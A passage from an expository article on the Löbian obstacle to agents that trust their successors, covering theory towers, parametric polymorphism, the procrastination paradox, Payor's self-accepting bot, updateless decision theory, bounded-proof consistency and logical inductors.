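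Extending the tower of theories postpones the problem. An agent that uses T_ω, which proves each Con(Tₙ), can give its successor the millionth theory, but then at most a million further handovers are possible. Starting at a larger ordinal gives the agents more freedom to choose the length of the descent, but every descending sequence of ordinals eventually ends. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes proof-based tiling as fairly well understood for finite chains of agents that defer to one another.

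### A descent that never ends

For Π1 goals, an artificial sequence of theories avoids the limit. Let T₀ be PA, and for each n let Wₙ be PA plus the axiom "If m is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC, then m is greater than n and T₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ is consistent." If ZFC is consistent, no such m exists, so the axiom is true for every n.

Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent, by considering two cases:

- Suppose ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that every theory in the tower is consistent, and a calculation shows that no number up to n + 1 codes a contradiction in ZFC. ZFC therefore proves the axiom of Wₙ₊₁, so Wₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
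- Suppose m is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC. By the axiom of Wₙ, T₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ is consistent. This theory proves that the theory one level below it is consistent, and it can verify by calculation that m is the smallest such code. It therefore proves the axiom of Wₙ₊₁, so Wₙ₊₁ is consistent.

An agent using W₀ can therefore approve one using W₁, which can approve one using W₂, and so on forever, even though each theory is weaker than the last. The agents can continue because each theory allows for a contradiction in ZFC at some unspecified number m, and no actual generation reaches the end of the countdown from m. This is a strange basis for trusting a successor, since nobody believes the axioms because they expect ZFC to be inconsistent. The approach also provides only consistency, so it does not help with existential goals.

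### Parametric polymorphism and bounded horizons

Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" lets every generation use the same theory, at the price of a bounded horizon. Let U be PA with a new constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and with the following axiom for each formula φ:

If κ > 0 and U proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

U refers to its own theorems, which the diagonal lemma permits, but it avoids the inconsistency of the earlier system S, which asserted its own consistency. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so every theorem of U is true if PA is sound. If κ is 1, the axioms require the theorems of U to be true when κ is 0, which they are. The same reasoning applies to 2, 3 and every later number. U proves its own consistency only on the condition that κ > 0, which it does not prove. Adding κ > 0 as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent.

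Suppose each agent acts only if U proves that no forbidden state will occur in the next κ steps. A considers a successor B that will take over at the next step and use the same rule. If κ is 0, A has nothing to prove. Otherwise, B will act on a proof in U that the κ steps after its own action are safe. From the axiom, A can conclude that κ − 1 of those steps are safe. A can check the first step directly, which makes κ steps in all. An agent that uses U can therefore approve a copy of itself, and the copy can do the same.

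Someone outside the system who trusts U can conclude that no forbidden state ever occurs, because κ could be any number. The agents' own argument establishes safety only for κ steps, so an agent that insists on a proof of the unlimited goal cannot use it to approve its successor. Each level of indirect trust also requires a larger κ. If B knows only that U proves there is a proof of φ, B must apply the axiom twice, which requires κ to be at least 2.

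The bound can also apply to the length of proofs. For any particular k, T proves "if P has a proof in T of at most k symbols, then P", because a finite check covers all such proofs. A can then approve a successor that never relies on longer proofs. But one of the main reasons to build a successor is to search further than A can, and this argument does not cover a successor that does.

### The procrastination paradox

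Existential goals show why an agent should not trust its successors too readily. Suppose the goal is that some agent eventually presses a button. A new agent takes over each day and presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Suppose also that each agent's theory includes the axiom that whatever the next agent's theory proves is true, at least for sentences of the form "some later agent will press the button".

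Today's agent can reason as follows. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or find a proof that a later agent will. In the second case, the proof is correct, so a later agent will press it. Either way, someone will press the button after today, so today's agent can wait. Every later agent finds the same proof if it has time to search for it, so nobody ever presses the button.

This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 note. Every agent has proved a false sentence. This is expected if they all use one theory, because a theory with these axioms about itself is vulnerable to Löb's theorem. But the argument also shows that an endless sequence of different theories, each with reflection axioms for the next, must prove false theorems. The sequence W₀, W₁, W₂, … shows that such a chain of trust is possible when each theory trusts only the consistency of the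 next.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a formal model where agents are part of their environment. They found that naive approaches fail because the agent either can put off an important task forever or cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

The approaches above avoid the paradox for different reasons. In a finite tower, the last agent cannot defer to anyone, so it has to press the button. Agents that use W₀, W₁, W₂, … know only that the next theory is consistent, so they cannot conclude that someone will press the button just because the next theory proves it. With parametric polymorphism, the goal becomes "someone presses the button now or within κ steps". U cannot prove that waiting achieves this, since κ might be 0, so the agent has to act at once. This prevents endless delay but also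 rules out short, harmless delays, unless the agent can verify directly that someone will press the button in time.

### Whether trust can stay outside the axioms

Some critics deny that Löb's theorem creates an obstacle. They argue that anyone who applies a formal system to the world already assumes that its theorems are true under the intended interpretation. That assumption concerns the relation between the symbols and the world, so it does not belong among the axioms. Similarly, a chess program plays by its rules without containing a statement that they are the correct rules of chess. On this view, A can hold its trust in T as a belief outside T, and can then rely on any proof in T, whether its own or B's.

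But the belief helps only if it affects A's decisions. Let T′ be T together with "whatever T proves is true". If A builds B because of its belief, A's decision relies on T′, even if nobody wrote the belief down as an axiom. A can then trust agents that rely on T alone. But a copy of A would also rely on T′, and A doesn't have the belief that whatever T′ proves is true. A belief that also covered itself would have the same defect as the axiom of S.

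Defenders of the objection answer that B's other beliefs do not matter, and could even be inconsistent, as long as B delivers only valid proofs in T. Both agents might use T′ to reason about their situation but act only on proofs in T.

This answer works for a successor that only proves theorems, but not for one that must make the same kind of decision as A. If both agents act only on proofs in T, A cannot approve B, because A's reason for approving B is not a proof in T. If A may act on its wider belief, then B, as a copy, may too, and A needs a reason to trust such decisions. The objection is right that A can use T without first proving it sound, as people do, and that T′ is a reasonable theory for someone who trusts T. But moving to T′ is one step up the tower, and the reply is right that this does not let an agent approve a copy of itself.

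The objection does suggest a different division of labour, in which the agent's designers supply the trust that the agent cannot.

### Payor's self-accepting bot

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gives a simple design of this kind. A program must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. Its designers want the program, and every successor in any chain that starts from it, to accept the chocolate, which stands for safe behaviour.

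Call X good if every member of every chain of accepted successors that starts with X takes the chocolate. Equivalently, X takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design is a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. Writing □ for provability in T, this bot is good exactly if

∀Y[□good(Y) → good(Y)].

If T is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that every program it proves good is good. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T proves that Y is not good, so from the general statement it could derive that it does not prove Y good. It could then derive its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

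Payor changes what the bot has to prove. Let good′ be a property for which

good′(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate ∧ ∀Y[X accepts Y → □good′(Y)].

The new definition requires only that a proof will exist for each accepted successor, not that the successor has the property. The definition is circular, but good′ appears on its right-hand side only inside the provability operator □, so the diagonal lemma gives a formula that satisfies it. Löb's theorem implies that all such formulas are provably equivalent, so bots built with different versions still accept one another.

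The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly if T proves good′(Y). For this bot, good′ reduces to

∀Y[□good′(Y) → □good′(Y)],

which is a truth of logic. The bot therefore accepts a copy of itself. Payor shows that it also accepts the original bot, and indeed every successor that the original bot would accept. He notes that someone else had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

Payor assumes that T is sound because the proof in T does not by itself establish that the whole chain will take the chocolate. Consistency would not be enough, as the theory T\* = PA + ¬Con(PA) shows. Let X be a program that takes the chocolate but always accepts a successor Y that refuses it. T\* proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that good′(Y) is provable, and hence proves good′(X). A new bot that uses T\* would accept X, and X's successor would refuse the chocolate. The original design would reject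 X even with T\*, because a calculation refutes good(X) and T\* is consistent.

If a finite calculation can confirm each acceptance, a chain of one successor is safe as long as T is consistent. A chain of two is safe as long as T + Con(T) is consistent, and each further successor requires the next theory in the tower to be consistent. The bot never asserts that these theories are consistent, so it does not have to move to a weaker theory at each handover. Its designers have to believe they are consistent instead. It is enough for them to believe that T proves no false existential claims of the kind a calculation could confirm, since this implies consistency at every level.

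Payor calls the result "quite brittle". A different bot could accept Y if T proves that there is a proof of good′(Y). If T is sound, this bot accepts exactly the same successors as Payor's. But Payor's bot rejects it, because T would have to prove □□good′(Y) → □good′(Y) for every Y, and Löb's theorem rules that out for the same reason as before. Payor's bot accepts successors that search for proofs in nearly the same way it does, but it still has no general trust in T.

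### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose actions by expected utility instead of requiring a proof of success. Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to probabilistic reasoning. They also use a weaker notion of trust, in which an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making an observation, instead of updating on the observation.

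An agent using UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. Any policy that includes self-modification has an "effective" counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without modifying anything. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later decision.

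The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will choose red, so it could benefit from modifying itself to choose green. A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such cases.

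Their main theorem does so while allowing the agent to be uncertain about its later choices. It assumes that each self-modification changes exactly one response and cannot trigger another modification. The agent also knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions it will choose. The proof compares forcing a later response with leaving it open:

1. Forcing the response is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action and a later response.
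2. The agent expects its later self to choose a response at least as good as the one in that combination.
3. The best action that leaves the later choice open is therefore at least as good as any self-modification.

Step 2 rests on a strong assumption, which Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax". The agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be must be at least as high as if it already knew that choice, though it need not know it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* notes that if the estimate falls short by at most ε, no self-modification is better by more than ε. For an agent that learns, the error would have to shrink to zero for all available self-modifications together.

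These theorems do not guarantee that the agent will achieve its goal, because trust here means only that the agent does not prefer a change. An agent with badly mistaken probabilities could satisfy the assumptions and leave a harmful policy in place. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could prove its successor would meet the goal, and the theorems do not remove the Löbian obstacle for that kind of agent.

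## Acting on undecided sentences with bounded proofs and probabilities

If T is consistent, an agent that waits for T to prove Con(T) will wait forever, but it may still face decisions that depend on Con(T). It can replace Con(T) with weaker statements that T does prove, or it can assign Con(T) a probability.

### A bet on whether a search will halt

Suppose a program goes through all strings of symbols in order of length and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in T. It runs forever exactly if T is consistent. Someone offers an agent a ticket for $99 that pays $100 if the program is still running after a year. If the agent gives this probability p, the expected value of the ticket in dollars is

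100p − 99,

so the agent should buy it if p is greater than 0.99.

Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 in T has n or fewer symbols. If proofs use 16 different symbols and the program checks 10¹⁸ strings per second, it will check all strings of up to 21 symbols in a year and up to 22 symbols in a century. Con(T, 22) therefore guarantees that the ticket pays. A better program might find a long contradiction without trying every string, but it would still have to write it down. At 10¹⁸ symbols per second, it could write about 3 × 10²⁵ symbols in a year, so Con(T, 10²⁶) covers that case too.

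A bet without a deadline depends on Con(T) itself. Suppose the agent receives $1 now and must pay $1,000 if the program ever halts. If the agent gives Con(T) probability q, the expected value is

1 − 1000(1 − q),

which is 90 cents for q = 0.9999 and −$9 for q = 0.99. Even here, the distant future matters only if the agent cares about it as much as the present. If it values each year's payments 5% less than the previous year's, a payment of $1,000 more than 200 years away is worth less than 4 cents today. An agent that is sure the program will run for 200 years should then accept the bet, even if it expects the program to halt eventually.

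Similarly, suppose an agent acts on a k-symbol proof in T that a machine will avoid all forbidden states for the next million steps. If the claim is false, a calculation of c symbols refutes it, and the proof and calculation together form a contradiction of roughly k + c symbols. The agent can therefore rely on its proof if T has no contradiction of about that length. It needs Con(T) only for a guarantee that covers all future steps or proofs of every length.

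### Short proofs of finite consistency

If T is consistent, it proves Con(T, n) for each n by a finite check, but the length of this check grows exponentially with n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of these statements whose length grows only as a power of n. He had already shown that, for some ε > 0, the proofs need at least n^ε symbols. Pudlák proved in 1986 that the answer is yes for many theories, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, as he recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

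His short proofs, like Artemov's selector for consistency, use a partial definition of truth to show that every line of a proof with at most n symbols is true. The hard part is keeping the definition and the proofs about it short.

Friedman's lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof in T with n or fewer symbols". If T is consistent, this sentence is true, so every proof of it in T has more than n symbols. The sentence follows from a finite consistency statement by a short proof, so that statement cannot have a very short proof.

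The two bounds are close for theories that have finitely many axioms, can code finite sequences, and allow a proof to name an object once it has shown that one exists. In such a theory, the shortest proof of Con(T, n) has at most a constant times n symbols and at least a constant times n/(log n)², so a proof that excludes contradictions of a given length must be roughly that long itself.

Adding Con(T) as an axiom makes the proofs much shorter, because each statement Con(T, n) then follows by substituting a particular number into a general law. For n = 10²⁶, the proof takes little more space than the 87 binary digits needed to write n. Con(T) would therefore be useful even to an agent interested only in bets with deadlines. Pudlák notes that this difference in length also gives an indirect proof of the second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), it would have shorter proofs of the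 finite statements than Friedman's bound allows.

### Why all the finite statements do not give Con(T)

Con(T) is equivalent to the claim that Con(T, n) holds for every n. A weak theory can even prove that T proves each of these statements. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a program that writes out the proofs in polynomial time, and S¹₂ proves that the program always succeeds. It follows that T proves

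∀n Prov(⌜Con(T, ṅ)⌝).

As with Artemov's selector proofs, removing Prov to reach ∀n Con(T, n) requires an instance of uniform reflection that a consistent T does not prove. The separate proofs of Con(T, n) do not combine into one because they need increasingly complicated definitions of truth as n grows.

An agent that already relies on T can use the short proofs to save time, but they don't provide an independent check on T, just as no proof in T of T's consistency does.

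The proofs probably get much longer for stronger theories. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) states Pudlák's conjecture that no power of n bounds the length of T's proofs of Con(T + Con(T), n). If he is right, an agent that uses T can rule out short contradictions in its own theory with fairly short proofs, but not in the theory it would have after accepting Con(T). A proof of the general conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, an open problem about the limits of efficient computation, so one is unlikely soon.

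Some unprovable truths do not lengthen proofs in this way. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš about theories that have finitely many axioms and can code sequences. Each such theory T has a true, unprovable Rosser-type sentence φ for which the length of T's proofs of Con(T + φ, n) grows only as a power of n.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

An agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by endorsing only proofs up to a fixed length, but justifying that endorsement can require long proofs. Let □(k, A) mean that A has a proof in T with k or fewer symbols. T proves □(k, A) → A for any particular k and A. If A is 0 = 1, this conditional is equivalent to Con(T, k), so by Friedman's bound its proof needs at least k^ε symbols.

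A designer would prefer a single argument that covers every budget. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that such an argument leads back to Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a formula and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves

∀k [□(f(k), p(k)) → p(k)],

then there is a number m such that T proves p(k) for all k > m.

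How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof T needs to show that a given proof exists. Critch expects this length to be only a constant multiple of the original proof's length in realistic systems. If so, any f that outgrows every constant multiple of log k is fast enough, including f(k) = k.

The proof of Critch's theorem follows Löb's, with a formula ψ(k) in place of the sentence L:

ψ(k) ↔ [□(g(k), ψ(k)) → p(k)],

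where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. The argument first proves a general statement about all large k, which takes a fixed number of symbols. Applying the statement to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the result fits within the budget g(k). Limiting the length of proofs therefore does not block Löb's argument, because its steps are short compared with the limit.

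Suppose p(k) states that the action chosen by an agent with budget k is safe. The designer wants T to prove that, for every budget, the action is safe if the agent finds a proof of its safety within that budget. By Critch's theorem, T proves this only if it also proves that the action is safe for all sufficiently large budgets. T can still prove the designer's claim for each budget separately, but the proofs get longer as the budget grows.

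Critch's theorem also shows how two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof with at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though it may seem that each would wait for the other until its search ran out. Finding a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so T proves □(k, p(k)) → p(k) for all k, where p(k) states that they cooperate. The theorem then implies that p(k) is true for all large enough k. Self-endorsement is harmless here because finding the proof makes the programs cooperate, whereas proving Con(T) does not make T consistent.

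Ahrenbach describes this as leaning into Löb's theorem, whereas his own logics avoid it. Some details remain open. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) asks how large k must be for the two copies to cooperate, and asks for a proof, for a specific system, that T itself can establish the growth-rate comparisons Critch's argument uses. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have checked many results about such programs in the proof assistant Lean. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they prove only that the outcome follows if the question has a particular answer.

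### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed another response to the Löbian obstacle. A system cannot define truth for its own language, but they showed that it might describe its own probabilities almost exactly. Their proposal, announced in the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a language containing a symbol for P itself. P must obey the laws of probability and logic. It must also satisfy a reflection principle for all rational numbers a and b:

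If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

P is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but it need not know them exactly.

The post's example is a sentence that has, in effect, the content "this sentence has probability below 30%". By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence W that is provably equivalent to P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3. The reflection principle leaves only one possible probability for W:

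- If P(W) < 0.3, then P is certain of this and therefore certain of W, so P(W) = 1.
- If P(W) > 0.3, then P is certain of this and therefore certain that W is false, so P(W) = 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) = 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(W) lies between 0.29999 and 0.30001, and the same holds for any narrower range around 0.3. It assigns a 30% chance to P(W) being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to it being at least 0.3. This solution depends on the strict inequalities in the principle. If the principle also applied to true statements with ≤ in place of <, P would assign probability 1 to P(W) being exactly 0.3. It would then assign probability 0 to W, which contradicts P(W) = 0.3.

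P does not represent its own probabilities exactly, so it can assign probability 1 to a false sentence. Let E be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜E⌝) < 1. If P(E) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to E, which is a contradiction. So P(E) = 1, and P also assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P(E) < 1. An agent that uses P therefore cannot assume that everything it is certain of is true.

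Christiano and his co-authors proved that for any consistent theory there is a function P that satisfies the principle and gives every axiom probability 1. They used a fixed-point theorem, which shows that such a function exists but not how to compute it. According to the post, nobody had yet worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

The principle does not determine G's probability either. If T is ω-consistent, both T + G and T + ¬G are consistent. Applying the existence theorem to each theory gives two functions that assign probability 1 to the axioms of T, but one also assigns probability 1 to G and the other to ¬G.

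A commenter on the post described a choice in which an agent that satisfies the principle does badly. Let H be equivalent to P(⌜H⌝) < 0.1, so that P(H) = 0.1. Option A pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true. Option B pays $5. Option A seems worth $9. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the principle does not constrain the probability it gives H on the supposition that it chooses A. That probability may be above 0.5, in which case the agent values A at less than $5 and chooses B.

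### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that does compute its probabilities, treating them as market prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The algorithm sets new prices every day while a slow process lists the theorems of T.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. On any day, many assignments of truth values are still plausible, meaning they agree with elementary logic and the theorems listed so far. Each assignment gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader computable in polynomial time can exploit them.

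Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every theory whose axioms a program can list. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has no expected profit. They require trades to vary continuously with prices so that such prices exist. Without this requirement, a trader could buy a sentence equivalent to "my price is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would stop it trading. If its orders have to change gradually, it makes no trade at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells.

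A logical inductor can learn a pattern of theorems long before their proofs are found. Suppose a program can generate each φₙ in time polynomial in n, and T proves all of them. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for the proof, and make at least a cent on each.

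This applies to finite consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let φₙ be Con(T, f(n)). Each φₙ is easy to write down because f(n) can be described without being computed. If T is consistent, every φₙ is a theorem. The inductor therefore becomes confident by day n that T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, even if checking this would take far longer than n days.

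An inductor that receives the theorems of PA can learn about ZFC in the same way. The prices of ZFC's finite consistency statements approach $1 if ZFC is consistent and $0 if it is not, since PA then refutes all the statements from some n onwards. These prices depend on whether ZFC is consistent, whereas T proves its own finite consistency statements whether or not T is consistent. But the guarantee assumes that PA is consistent.

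### What a logical inductor concludes about G

The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Every theorem of T has a limiting price of $1. G and Con(T) have the same limiting price because T proves they are equivalent. If T neither proves nor refutes Con(T), that price is strictly between $0 and $1.

If the price of G approached 0, a trader could buy one share when the price first fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares. T never refutes G, so G always remains plausible and the value of the trader's shares would have no upper limit. The trader would therefore exploit the market. The same strategy with shares in ¬G prevents the price of G from approaching 1.

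The argument applies equally to G and ¬G, so it gives no reason to expect G to be true. The criterion does not determine the limiting price of G, because T never proves or refutes G and so never settles the traders' bets on it. That price depends on details of the construction, such as the order in which the algorithm considers traders. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting price differs from $0 and $1 by at least an amount that depends on how complicated the sentence is.

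If T refutes Con(T), the probability an inductor for T assigns to Con(T) converges to 0, even when T is consistent. This happens with T\* = PA + ¬Con(PA). An inductor for T\* assigns probability approaching 1 to the claim that T\* is inconsistent, and also, for each particular length, to the claim that T\* has no proof of a contradiction of that length.

The inductor's growing confidence in the finite statements does not raise its probability for Con(T) to 1. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed requiring that a reasoner's confidence in a Π1 sentence approach certainty as it sees more and more instances of the sentence. A reasoner can meet this requirement by believing every Π1 sentence until a counterexample appears, and in the long run it will be right about every Π1 sentence, including G. But no computable method can both satisfy the requirement and give all arithmetical sentences probabilities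 that are coherent in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues give up the requirement.

This affects the bet without a deadline. Suppose the limiting price of Con(T) is 90 cents. In the limit, the inductor assigns probability 0 to the search program halting by any particular date, since T refutes each such claim, but probability 0.1 to it halting at some time. That 0.1 belongs to non-standard models, in which the code of the contradiction is larger than every ordinary number. An agent that used q = 0.9 in the earlier formula would expect to lose $99 and would refuse the bet, even though it is certain that it won't have to pay by any particular date. If the agent discounts future payments, the expected loss disappears and it should accept.

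### Trust in later probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a theorem about self-trust, which proof-based agents could not have in general. The theorem assumes that T is consistent and can represent computable functions. It concerns sentences φₙ that a program can write down in polynomial time and, for each n, a later day f(n) that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). On day n, conditional on its probability for φₙ on day f(n) being above p, the inductor assigns φₙ a probability of at least p, up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

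The theorem uses a gradual threshold because an exact threshold p would fail for a sentence equivalent to "my price on day f(n) will be at most p", which is false whenever the later price is above p. The theorem also implies little if the inductor considers a later price above p very unlikely.

This trust differs from the reflection principles of arithmetic because it does not imply that the later probability will be accurate for any particular sentence. It adds almost nothing for G, because the probability assigned to G converges, so the current probability and later ones will eventually be nearly the same whether or not G is true.

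Logical induction still gives an agent probabilities to act on before it has a proof. Levine suggests using it to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents it as a partial solution to the problem that no real reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. An agent that must decide today cannot use these guarantees to show that the probability it currently assigns to Con(T, 10²⁶) is reasonable.

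### Acting on Con(T) and believing it

Betting odds show the difference Brauer drew between a practical reason to act as if T were consistent and evidence that it is. An agent that gives Con(T) probability 0.9999 should accept $1 in return for a promise to pay $1,000 if the search program ever halts. It should refuse if the promised payment is $1,000,000, because its expected loss would be $99. Someone certain of Con(T) would accept both bets. An agent can therefore act on Con(T) at low stakes without being certain of it.

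Adding Con(T) to the axioms is a stronger form of acceptance, because it treats Con(T) as certain in every later proof. It can also produce a contradiction, as T\* shows, even if the agent only wants a useful working assumption. Adding finite consistency statements doesn't have this risk, because a consistent T already proves them all.

A logical inductor can assume Con(T) without assigning it probability 1. Its probabilities conditional on Con(T) form a logical inductor for T + Con(T), while its original probability for Con(T) stays the same. If T + Con(T) proves that a machine is safe, then T proves that the machine is safe if T is consistent, so the limiting probability that the machine is safe is at least that of Con(T). The agent can weigh the remaining doubt against what it would lose if the machine were unsafe.

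Chow imagines a person who finds only the finite statements meaningful and has no opinion about Con(T) as usually understood. She should make the same bets as a firm believer in Con(T) whenever the deadline falls within the range of finite statements she accepts. They can differ over a promise with no time limit if they care about payments in the distant future as much as payments now.
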